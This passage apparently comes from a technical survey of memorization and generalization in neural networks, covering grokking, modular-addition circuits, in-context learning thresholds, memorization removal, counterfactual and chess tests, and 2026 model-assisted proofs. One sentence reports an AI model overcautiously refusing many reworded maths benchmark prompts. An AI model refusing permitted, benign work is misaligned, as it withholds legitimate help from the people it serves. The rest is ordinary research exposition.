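The results also depend on how long training lasts. Tan and colleagues measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps and 3.95 after 256,000, when the figure was still rising slowly. A few bits per parameter is therefore a reasonable estimate for random text, but 3.6 doesn't hold for every network and task.

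Basareh and colleagues criticize earlier work for training too briefly and adjusting too few training settings. With more thorough searches, they found that the network's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token, has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts. The total number of parameters grows much faster, because the network also keeps a list of values for every person or thing in the facts. For 49,920 facts, these lists contained about 316,000 of the network's 321,000 parameters. With all parameters counted, capacity levels off at about two bits per parameter.

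Their experiments with patterned facts are more surprising. When every relation held in both directions, as "sibling of" does, smaller networks could store the same number of facts, which suggests they didn't store the two directions entirely separately. This saving disappeared when the researchers tuned only the learning rate and the number of examples per step. Whether a network uses a pattern or stores the facts one by one can therefore depend on training details unrelated to the task.

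How much a network memorizes also depends on how it is trained. Tan and colleagues trained the same small set of added weights to do three-digit addition, either on correct answers or by reinforcement learning. At equal accuracy, the weights trained on correct answers held about three times as much information about particular training examples. The researchers also planted two-digit secrets in the answers of a training set. Training on those answers stored 92% of the secret bits, while reinforcement learning stored none, because the model hardly ever output a secret and so wasn't rewarded for it.

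A network can generalize without delay even when it has ample room to store the training answers. Song and Ye found this in some of the networks they trained on arithmetic with remainders. Their result complicates the idea that networks fill their capacity before they generalize. Morris and colleagues connect that idea with grokking, the late jump from memorizing to generalizing.

### Structure that a limited learner can extract

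Random sequences fill a network's capacity without teaching it anything useful. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of what there is to learn in a set of data. Consider every program that can predict the data X within a time limit T. For each one, add the length of the program to the number of bits needed to encode the data using its predictions. If P* is the program with the smallest total, then

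epiplexity = length of P*

time-bounded entropy = the expected value of log₂(1/P*(X))

Epiplexity is the structure that a learner with limited computing time can extract, and time-bounded entropy is what still looks random to it. For a thousand coin tosses, the best program gives each side a probability of one half. That program is very short, so epiplexity is close to zero. The time-bounded entropy is about 1,000 bits. For a string that alternates 0 and 1, both are small.

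Finzi and colleagues illustrate the difference with cellular automata, rows of cells that each switch on or off according to their own state and their two neighbours'. They trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. Under rule 15 the models soon predicted the result almost perfectly, so there was little structure (epiplexity) and little randomness (entropy). Under rule 30 they made no progress, which indicates high entropy and almost no epiplexity. Under rule 54 they kept improving, and epiplexity was high.

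All three rules are equally short, so Kolmogorov complexity would hardly distinguish them. It ignores running time, so by this measure a chess tablebase is no more complex than the few pages of rules that could generate it. A learner without enough compute to work out the results from the rules has to learn something else.

A rough way to estimate epiplexity is to add up how far a network's loss, its penalty for bad predictions, exceeds its final value over the course of training. If the loss on four successive batches of 1,000 tokens is 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits per token, the estimate is (3 + 1) × 1,000 = 4,000 bits. Finzi and colleagues also have a more rigorous method, which typically takes two to ten times as long and gives lower figures.

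Epiplexity describes the data and the time limit, not the contents of a particular network. It also doesn't separate rules from stored entries. If the same phone book recurs throughout the data, the best program will store it, and the phone book's length will count as structure.

### Removing memorization from the weights

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to locate and remove memorization in a network's weights. Loss curvature measures how sharply the loss bends upward as the weights move in a given direction. For one memorized passage, the curvature is high in a few directions, because a slight change along them stops the network from reproducing the passage. Those directions differ from passage to passage, so they look almost flat when curvature is averaged over a lot of text, while directions that many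 inputs rely on remain curved.

The researchers split the weights into components, ranked them by average curvature and removed the flattest. This ranking is close to Evans's idea of counting how many answers an inner state helps to cause. After they edited three layers of OLMo-2 7B, its exact recitation of memorized passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On famous quotations, which they had not used to choose the edit, it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, and its other skills declined by very different amounts.

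| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |

Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% for the names of companies' chief executives but hardly changed for countries' largest cities. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original, but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

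The method also worked on an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its pictures. Before the edit, the classifier gave the random label for 81.6% of those pictures and the true label for 10.5%. Afterwards the figures were 3.5% and 66.5%, and accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Evidently the network could already recognize most of these pictures before the edit, but the memorized labels overrode the answers it would otherwise have given.

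The separation is imperfect, however. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have erased the memories, which might return with further training. In the language model, a simpler edit that ignored curvature and removed the smallest components of one layer's weights reduced recitation about as much. Flat components may also perform precise computations that few inputs need, so the loss of arithmetic could mean either that the model had memorized many sums or that it calculated them with components that hardly any other task uses.

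## How training turns stored answers into a computed rule

For one kind of arithmetic, researchers can tell memorized sums from calculated ones because they have worked out how a small network does the calculation. Early in training, the network stores the answers to its training examples. Much later, it computes them by a rule that also works for sums it has never seen. Researchers call this late jump in solving new cases "grokking."

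### The delay

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first described the jump in *Grokking*. They trained small networks on operations such as division modulo 97, in which the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, like the hours on a clock. They gave the network each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. A network trained on half of the possible divisions got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of solving the other half until step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to get nearly all of those right.

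The delay was longest when the training set was barely large enough. In one task, networks learned to combine rearrangements of five objects after training on 25–30% of the full table. Removing another 1% of the data lengthened the typical delay by 40–50%. With much more data, accuracy on training examples and on new ones rose together. Weight decay, which steadily pulls a network's weights towards zero during training, let networks learn from less than half as many examples as they needed with most of the other settings that Power and colleagues tried.

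The networks failed to learn the rule behind some tables. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorized the training examples, even when those covered 95% of the table. That formula is very short, so training won't necessarily find a rule in the time allowed just because the rule is short.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the rule that a small transformer learned for addition modulo 113. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. The network trained on about 3,830 of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, or 30%. Storing the answers to those pairs takes about 26,000 bits. The network has over 200,000 weights, which is more than enough room to store them even at the low capacity per parameter that Song and Ye measured.

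The trained network treats each number as a position on a circle and adds by rotating. For a whole number k, called a frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The network turns a into the angle wa and b into the angle wb. It represents each angle by its cosine and sine.
2. It combines these to get the cosine and sine of the total angle:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

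   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. It scores each possible answer c by how close its angle is to the total:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

4. It adds up the scores from several frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

For example, 50 + 100 is 150, which is 37 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the number 50 becomes an angle of 70.1° and 100 becomes 140.2°. These add up to 210.3°, the angle for 37, so 37 scores 1. But 45 scores 0.998 at this frequency, which is too close to separate the two reliably. The network therefore uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 37 gets a total of 5 and 45 gets only 1.4.

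Nanda and colleagues checked this account by intervening on the output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the predictions much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. Each frequency helps produce all 12,769 answers, so the network easily meets Evans's condition that many answers share an inner cause.

The rule doesn't need a separate entry for each pair of symbols. But like the pamphlet in Levesque's Summation Room, it still contains a small table, because the network has to store an angle for each of the 113 symbols. A 114th symbol would have no angle until the network trained on it.

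Other networks learn other rules for the same sums. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes earlier work that found two algorithms, a "Clock" like the one above and a less familiar one called "Pizza". Networks that use the Clock can also learn different frequencies. Knowing that a network computes its answers is therefore not enough to identify the computation.

### Three phases

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could measure how much the network relied on them at different points in training. Restricted loss measures how good the predictions are when only those frequencies are kept in the output. Excluded loss measures the predictions on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, which should disrupt answers computed by the rule but not stored ones.

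| Phase | Epochs (passes through the training data) | Predictions with only the five frequencies | Training-pair predictions without them | Predictions on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Poor | Improve | Poor |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Start to improve | Get worse | Poor |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keep improving | Level off | Suddenly improve |

The rule had been growing for thousands of epochs by around epoch 10,000, when the network seems from outside to discover it. During that time, the network's answers on the training pairs came to depend on the rule, but accuracy on new pairs stayed low because the stored solution interfered. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the stored solution as noise that badly hampers the rule until cleanup removes it.

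This roughly reverses McDermott's conversion of a program into a table, except that no answer has to switch at a definite point. In Nanda and colleagues' network, both solutions add to an answer's score at the same time, so the answer can be partly stored and partly computed, and the proportions can shift smoothly during training.

These measures depend on knowing the finished rule, so nobody could have used them to predict the jump in advance. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) instead tried to predict its timing from the training settings, using 384 combinations of them. Doubling the data cut the time to generalization by a factor of about four, while doubling the network's width cut it by a factor of only about 1.2. The fitted formula explained 73% of the variation, so its predictions are useful but imprecise.

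### Why the rule replaces the table

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the replacement of stored answers by a computed rule to differences in the size of the weights that circuits need. Training rewards a network for giving the right answer a high score, which requires large weights, but weight decay penalizes large weights. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores with small weights, so training with weight decay strengthens efficient circuits at the expense of inefficient ones.

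Each extra training example makes a stored solution more costly, because the network has to store another answer. A rule already covers the new example, so its cost stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that storing costs one unit of weight for every ten examples and the rule costs 120 units. The two are equally efficient at 1,200 examples, which is then the critical dataset size. Below it, storing is cheaper, and above it the rule is. (The argument resembles the one about program length, but here the cost is the size of the weights, not the number of bits.)

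The network ends up with the more efficient solution, which needs smaller weights to produce the same output, but efficiency doesn't explain the delay. For a delay, the network must also learn the rule more slowly than it stores the answers. Varma and colleagues showed that these two conditions are enough with a simulation that used two fixed tables, one with right answers for the test examples and one with wrong answers. The simulation grokked when the table with the right answers was more efficient but slower to strengthen. Neither table computed anything, so the explanation doesn't depend on how the better solution produces its answers.

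The researchers measured the weights that real networks needed for a given score, training on random labels to test storing and on large datasets to test the rule. As expected, the weights needed grew with the number of stored examples and stayed flat for the rule. The researchers also predicted two effects that nobody had reported.

One prediction is ungrokking, in which a network that has learned the rule goes back to storing answers when it continues training on a set smaller than the critical size. Below that size, storing is the more efficient solution. Networks that had trained on all 12,769 sums and then continued on a small subset kept perfect accuracy on the subset, but their accuracy on the other sums fell to nearly zero. As the theory also predicted, the drop came at almost the same dataset size whatever the strength of weight decay. Many other arithmetic tasks gave the same result.

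The other effect is semi-grokking, a late jump to middling accuracy when the two solutions are equally efficient. Under the theory, this was possible but not certain, since one solution might have taken over completely. Of 200 runs near the critical size, at least six ended in clear semi-grokking, and one example reached 83% accuracy on new sums. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully.

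The critical size depended on what the network had already learned. A network that started from random weights reached about 70% accuracy with around 2,000 sums, while networks that already had the rule kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Networks trained on the same current data can therefore behave differently because of their earlier training.

The theory's larger gap is that it relies on weight decay, but Power and colleagues' most dramatic example of grokking used none. Varma and colleagues suggest that ordinary training has an effect similar to weight decay's, but weaker. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking in their own networks without weight decay or something like it.

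Two 2026 papers suggest that a late jump in test accuracy may have more than one cause. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* reports a delayed, abrupt improvement in a network too simple to memorize its noisy training data. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* warns that similar learning curves can be delayed for different reasons. A late jump therefore isn't enough to show that a rule has replaced stored answers. Nanda and colleagues make a convincing case because they found the rule in the weights.

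To find out why only some networks show a delay between memorizing and learning the rule, Song and Ye compared how long networks of different sizes took to store random labels with how long they took to learn modular division. Storing took much longer when the labels filled more of the network's capacity, rising from about 37 epochs at a tenth of capacity to about 3,100 at half, by their fitted formula. Small networks therefore found the rule before they could finish memorizing. Consistent delays began at roughly the network size where memorizing became faster than learning the rule. By the formulas, no size of network would show a delay every time above a modulus of about 168, and none of the sizes tested did at 197 or 199.

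### Learning from examples in a prompt

A similar threshold appears when a network has to learn a task from its prompt, with no change to its own weights. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) gave transformers prompts with up to 16 examples. Each example showed eight numbers and a result, their weighted sum plus some noise. The eight hidden weights were the task, and the network had to predict the next result. The examples were always fresh, so there were no answers to memorize, but the hidden weights came from a fixed list of tasks.

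The best method for the tasks on the list is to remember all of them, check how well each fits the prompt, and average them, giving more weight to those that fit better. This method does badly on a task that isn't on the list. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, also takes plenty of computing, but it estimates the hidden weights directly from the examples, so it works for any task without storing an entry for each one.

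With up to about 64 tasks, the transformers behaved as if they had memorized the list of tasks. With more, they moved towards ridge regression. Training on more examples per task pushed the networks towards memorization if the number of tasks was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, and towards ridge regression if it was above, even though memorizing the list would have given a lower training loss. For a smaller network, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, and making the small network wider or deeper raised it. Both results fit the idea that the networks generalize when storing the list becomes too difficult.

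Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) expressed this idea as a formula in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. One of their tasks was to predict the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn. Suppose the training data came from just two urns, one with 20% red balls and the other with 80%. After three reds and a blue, a memorizing predictor assigns a high probability to the 80% urn and gives the next ball a 76% chance of being red. A generalizing predictor that allows for any proportion of red gives 67%. If the balls come from a new urn with 60% red, the generalizing predictor's estimate will approach 60% as more balls are drawn, while the memorizing predictor's will settle at 80%.

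The formula treats a network's prediction as a weighted average of these two predictors. After N training steps, the weights are given by

log(weight on memorizing / weight on generalizing) = γN^(1−α) × ΔL − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

Here ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training tasks. K_M and K_G are the description lengths of the memorizing and generalizing predictors, which the researchers estimated by compressing each predictor's code and data. The memorizing predictor is longer because it includes every task. The first term favors it for fitting the training data better, and grows as training goes on. The second term penalizes it for its length.

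With only three fitted numbers, α, β and γ, the formula predicted the networks' outputs very well, including in conditions the researchers had not used for fitting. In the regression task it explained 97% of the variation. This is strong evidence about the networks' behaviour, but the method doesn't use the weights, so it doesn't show that the networks contain two separate predictors and average them.

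The formula implies that networks should generalize first and memorize later, the opposite of grokking, because the length penalty dominates early in training. Networks trained on a moderate number of tasks did follow this order. In modular addition, the network memorized first because that was faster, even though the rule was simpler.

Wurgaft and colleagues also disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what happens above the threshold. The Wurgaft formula implies that a network trained on many tasks will still drift towards memorizing, only very slowly, and they observed such a drift in the urn task. If this drift is general, the threshold partly reflects how long researchers are willing to train. But when Raventós and colleagues trained small networks for four times as long, the threshold didn't move. The formula does allow for a practically endless delay when there are so many tasks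 that both predictors give nearly the same predictions. It also fits the finding that wider networks memorize more, because the penalty on length is smaller for them.

### When no rule covers all the data

In these experiments a short rule fits every training example, so a network that learns the rule no longer needs the stored answers. Real data contain mistakes and exceptions, which a network can fit only by storing them.

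Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks on modular arithmetic with many wrong labels. The networks learned both the wrong labels and the general rule, but fitting the wrong labels kept the rule out of their answers. Even with 80% label noise, the researchers could extract the rule by its frequencies and get nearly perfect accuracy on new sums. Trying to split the network into memorizing and generalizing parts without using knowledge of the task recovered much less of the rule, which was spread across many neurons and couldn't be cleanly separated.

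The stored exceptions may depend on the rule. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports that language models trained on reasoning tasks with some wrong labels learned the general rule first and memorized the wrong labels afterwards. The circuits for the memorized labels appeared to contain the circuits for the rule. If so, removing the memorized labels could also damage the reasoning.

Rote learning can also be useful for later generalization. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters memorized a set of invented facts. After training on a meaningful question about some of those facts, they could answer the same question about the others, even when it was reworded. The models had generalized the way of asking for the facts, which themselves remained stored.

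### Larger models and less regular tasks

Early work showed that grokking is weaker outside arithmetic. *Omnigrok* (2022) produced it with images, film reviews and molecules, but only in a somewhat unusual training setup. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that large language models do some arithmetic in a similar way to Nanda and colleagues' network. However, most of what large language models learn has no such exact rule.

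Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten stages in the training of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model. They counted a text as memorized once the model's loss on it was low and stayed low. Different groups of texts reached that point at different times rather than all at once, and scores on related tests improved later. Scores on mathematics and coding improved only after the model had memorized many more texts than it needed for common-sense questions. OLMoE sends each piece of text through a few of its many subnetworks. Even after the loss on a set of texts had levelled off, the routes for different texts kept growing more alike, which suggests that the model was increasingly sharing its processing between them.

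The evidence for grokking in language models is weaker than in modular addition. A language model sees most of its training text about once, and its loss on a text can be low before it reaches that text, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. In that case, the low loss doesn't come from memorizing that particular text. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, also object that the OLMoE study trained each version of the model further before testing it, so the delays may not come from the original training alone.

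Muckatira and colleagues ran a closer analogue of the original experiment. They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters and tested whether the models gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. They separated test items whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text from items whose phrase had not. For five kinds of grammar, the models reached 80% accuracy on the familiar phrases before the unfamiliar ones. A sixth kind showed no delay, and the researchers left it out of the main analysis. Random splits of the items rarely produced delays as long. But phrases in the training text probably also contain more common words, and random splits don't rule that out as the cause of the delay.

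Memorization and generalization also overlap in time. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) tracked passages that the open Pythia models ended up memorizing. The loss on these passages diverged from the loss on comparison passages within the first 1,000 training steps, less than 1% of the total. Scores on a grammar test first levelled off at around 10,000 steps. Much of the memorization had happened by then, but the model kept those passages alongside its grammar. There was no sign of a cleanup phase in which grammar replaced the memorized passages.

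Researchers disagree about how significant grokking is. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a philosophical paper, describes the modular addition network as moving from rote memorization to principled understanding. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studied transformers that had to combine facts, and found that models followed the same reasoning paths whether or not they had grokked. According to this paper, grokking only connected memorized facts to existing circuits, and what the models had learned transferred poorly to new facts. Some models showed the late jump in accuracy without forming the circuit. Both views could be right about their own cases, because the rule for modular addition determines every answer, whereas combining facts also requires the model to have learned them.

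Large models don't necessarily settle on one strategy either. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models examples with reversed labels, such as negative film reviews marked "positive". A model that learns from the prompt should reverse its own labels, while one that relies on memorized patterns will keep the usual ones. During training, the models switched repeatedly between the two. One 32-billion-parameter model generalized consistently better after 4.5 trillion tokens of training than after 4.9 trillion.

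## What success on new problems shows

Researchers usually take success on new examples as evidence that a network has learned a rule, in grokking and elsewhere, because stored answers can't help with an input that isn't stored. That is true of policy A only because its default action is to stand still.

### Copying the nearest example

Suppose A has a better default, a nearest-neighbour rule. When a pair of position and goal has no entry, A copies the move from the stored pair whose coordinates differ least from the new one. On the eleven-by-eleven grid, A now makes the same move as B on 4,377 of the 4,641 pairs where it used to stand still. In the other 264, either the walker or the goal is in column 10 and the other is in column 11, or they share a column and one is in row 10 and the other in row 11. If A had entries for only 6,000 of the original 10,000 pairs, chosen at random, it would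 match B on about nine in ten of the rest.

A store of examples can get most new inputs right as long as its measure of closeness suits the task, and we can still point to the entry behind each answer. The measure no longer suits the grid once the wall is there, because the squares on either side of the wall in row 3 are two columns apart, but the walk between them takes 16 steps.

With a cleverer measure of closeness, a policy could need very few stored examples. Suppose two pairs count as close when the goal lies in the same direction, with left and right taking priority over up and down. Four stored examples, one for each direction, then reproduce B's rule on a grid of any size. It would be odd to call that policy a store, because nearly all of the rule is in the measure of closeness rather than in the examples.

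Whether an input is new in an interesting sense therefore depends on how we measure its distance from the training data. The grid has only four coordinates, but a photograph has thousands of pixels, and with so many dimensions even the closest training example can be far away. If each example is a list of 100 random yes-or-no answers, the closest of a million stored examples will typically still differ from a new one in about 26 answers.

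One common definition of "near enough" uses the convex hull of the training data, the region a tight wrapping around the examples would enclose. A new example inside the hull counts as interpolation and one outside it as extrapolation. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argue from theory and experiments in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that new examples almost never fall inside the hull when the data has more than 100 dimensions. Image classifiers therefore extrapolate on practically every new photo by this definition, including the easy ones, so the definition is a poor guide to how well a policy generalizes.

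*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) replies that although images nominally have many dimensions, they often lie in a much lower-dimensional space. Photos of a cup on a turntable, for instance, differ in thousands of pixels but depend on a single angle, so a photo taken at 45° is between those taken at 40° and 50°. This is a good reply, but we have to know which few quantities matter before we can say what is near, and nobody has a list of those quantities for a language model's training text.

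### Changing the wording or the rule

Testers can partly avoid this problem by changing one thing about a task that a policy does well. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes two such changes. The first rewords a question without changing its answer, so a model that reasons should still get it right, while one that recalls the original wording may fail. The second makes a small edit to the meaning that should change the answer, and a model that memorized the original question may still give the old answer.

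Chess allows a test of the first kind because the rules are the same in every position, while some positions are much more familiar than others. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked models for the best move in 1,500 positions. A third of the positions had each appeared at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. Another third came from ten random moves by each side. For the last third, they placed the kings and up to ten pieces a side on random squares.

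All the models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6, played worse as the positions became less familiar. On the scattered positions, models that did little or no written reasoning scored about the same as a player choosing legal moves at random. This is partly because an illegal move received the maximum penalty, the same as getting checkmated, and the random player never made one. A model could therefore score that badly and still find good moves when its moves were legal.

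The illegal moves are better evidence because they became much more frequent in unfamiliar positions, and a policy that had fully learned how the pieces move should not need to have seen similar boards. However, the models received each position as a line of text and had to work out where each piece stood, so some of the errors may have come from misreading the board. Written reasoning improved play, though each token helped less in unfamiliar positions. The comparison between companies used the lowest reasoning settings available.

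Other 2026 tests found smaller or less consistent effects. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 mechanical changes to the text of problems from an American mathematics competition, without altering their meaning or difficulty. All five models with downloadable weights did worse. The three closed models mostly still solved the problems, except that Claude refused many of the altered prompts.

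*MemoReason* (2026) replaced real names and other details in documents with invented ones, then asked questions that required reasoning about the text. When the replacement changed the right answer, all nine models did worse. On arithmetic questions, six of them dropped by 4.7% to 7.2%. When the answer stayed the same, only three got significantly worse. We would expect this if the models mostly worked from the document but sometimes relied on memorized details about the real people and places.

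A model that relies on stored answers should do worse when a task's rules change than when only its details change. *Absurd World* (2026) varies the two separately, so a tester can tell which change caused a failure. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked six models to work out the consequences of counterfactual premises. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but all six were far from perfect. The six models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where stable mechanisms usually determine what follows.

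### Addition in base nine

The 2026 tests build on an approach that Wu, Qiu and colleagues used in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) to test GPT-4 and other models of early 2023. They described a task as a function f_w(x) of an input x under background conditions w. They changed w and kept the general procedure, whereas ordinary tests change x. For example, 35 + 47 is 82 in base ten but 83 in base nine, where one carries at nine.

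"Reasoning or Reciting?" tested language models on 11 tasks under both normal and altered conditions. In one, the models had to judge whether a chess opening was legal after the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares. In another, they had to run programs in a version of Python that counts from one instead of zero. The models usually did better than chance under the altered conditions but much worse than under the normal ones, and in arithmetic some models' accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

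A model might fail such a test because it hasn't understood the new conditions. Wu and colleagues therefore added an easier question about each condition, such as which number follows 18 in base nine (it is 20). GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did worse on the main task than it did under the usual conditions. Giving it up to 16 worked examples of addition narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

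Wu and colleagues found that all the models added better in bases 8 and 16 than in 9 and 11. Bases 9 and 11 are closer to ten, but programmers use 8 and 16, so those two appear more often in text. A single procedure that took the base as an input should work equally well in common and rare bases. But the models that did better under normal conditions mostly also did better under the altered ones, so some of their skill did carry over. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting are ends of a continuum.

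*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) studied the same mixture in puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Oliver says, "I am a knight and Jacob is a knave," and Jacob says, "We are the same kind." Then Oliver must be a knight and Jacob a knave. If one word changes, so that Oliver calls Jacob a knight instead, both must be knights. A model that repeated a memorized answer to the first puzzle would therefore get the second wrong.

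Models trained on these puzzles often failed on slightly changed versions of puzzles they had solved, which is a sign of memorization. But the same training made them better at puzzles they had never seen. Memorization and reasoning ability rose together, so finding one in a model is not evidence against the other.

### What would refute the lookup table theory

*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* goes further than any of these experiments by claiming that similar training data is both necessary and sufficient for success. As it stands, this claim is hard to imagine refuting, because a defender can explain any success by saying that the training data must have contained something similar enough, and any failure by saying that it didn't.

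Testing the theory requires choosing a measure of similarity before seeing the results. Pleiss and colleagues did this with their count of master games, and their results fit the theory, since play got worse as positions became rarer. Equally good play on all three sets would have counted against the theory. But they did not test people, so we can't tell from their results whether rarity affects models more than people, as the theory predicts.

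According to the theory, models fail at long tasks because a task with more parts is more likely to include a rare one. If one part in a hundred is too rare for the model to handle, a task with 100 parts will include at least one such part about 63% of the time. But a model that made random errors on one part in a hundred would fail just as often, even if no part were rare, so failure on long tasks is weak evidence for the theory.

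A larger difficulty is that the theory allows a model to do a rare task by splitting it into common ones. Its example is a request to multiply 132 by 832 and name the capital of Bolivia. Few people have asked for both at once, but each half is common. If the parts can be arbitrarily small, this exception covers almost any task. Any proof splits into familiar logical steps, just as any sum in Levesque's Summation Room splits into single-digit sums. A policy that can find the right steps and order them correctly is computing, even if it looks up each step in a table.

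### Proofs that no training set contained

In October and November 2026, Anthropic's models found several new mathematical results. Two concern problems that computer science students learn early. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, as −7, 2 and 5 do. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers. All-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network, and its textbook method takes about n³ steps for n points. Under two widely used hypotheses, no method could lower these exponents. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman and Williams, 2026) refutes both hypotheses with methods that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. An internal Anthropic model found the proof, and Alman and Williams then simplified and strengthened it.

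The practical gain is tiny, since the lower exponent by itself would save less than 2% of the steps for a list of a billion numbers. But the result is strong evidence against a store of answers, because a model that repeated its training data would have given the opposite answer, the one in the literature. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a blog post, reproduces a note from about two years earlier whose writer describes both hypotheses as widely believed and thinks they are true. Later in October, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted another standard assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a proof that an internal Claude model had discovered.

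On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct and that it proves the right statement. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that his own checks of the original and of a later version with about 76,000 lines also passed.

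The models could not have stored the answers, since there were no such proofs to store. They also could not have succeeded by copying the proof of the nearest known theorem, because Lean rejects a proof with a single invalid step. A nearest-neighbour rule on the grid, by contrast, can be wrong on 264 pairs and still do well overall.

These results don't rule out that the models recombined known methods. Alman and Williams describe the 3SUM algorithm as a modification of an existing method for multiplying matrices, and the final steps from there to 3SUM and shortest paths were already known. By 2023, Williams and a student had tried the central approach with other matrix methods and left it in unpublished notes. Williams later gave two publicly available Claude models those notes and a 1982 paper on the matrix method that works. Each model reached the essential algorithm in two prompts. Without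 the notes, both failed at the first step in all three attempts. The public models could therefore combine the methods when given the notes, but they did not find the approach by themselves, as the internal model had.

It is also hard to say how much of the Riemann proof came from the model. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account that he led Claude to a promising setting and Claude then went far ahead of him. Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of one by Stepanov, who had worked on a related problem. Mathematicians also build on earlier arguments, so recombination doesn't make the proof a case of storing. Choosing which methods to combine and adapting them until they fit is computing by any of the definitions used so far.

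The proofs also don't show whether the models have a single internal model of number theory or a large collection of separately learned techniques and some way of chaining them, since either could produce the same Lean code.

Whether success on a new problem refutes the lookup table theory depends on what counts as a task. If the task was to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the training data contained no similar success, so the theory is wrong. If the task was thousands of small steps, each similar to something in the literature, the theory survives, but it no longer describes anything like a lookup table.

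Models of the same year played illegal chess moves and proved famous theorems, but they worked under different conditions. The models playing chess had to answer a single prompt, several of them with as little reasoning as the settings allowed, while the proof of the Riemann hypothesis took weeks of work with a mathematician. Choi's distinction between answering at once and having room to write out the working probably explains some of the difference. The internal models were also stronger than those in the chess experiment.

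### Failing without having stored

Success on new problems doesn't always show that a policy computes its answers, and failure is even weaker evidence that it stores them. Policy B computes every move and still walks into the wall. Nanda and colleagues' network also computes its answers, but it would fail on a 114th number. Robot policies that do well in training can also fail when someone rearranges the scene.

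Someone who has memorized Levesque's Book B can add numbers of any length, but the book's table of single-digit sums is for base ten. If we asked this person for sums in base nine and gave them no time to work out a new table, they would get many wrong. Wu and colleagues suspect that people in general would do worse under unfamiliar conditions when rushed, but not when they had enough time.

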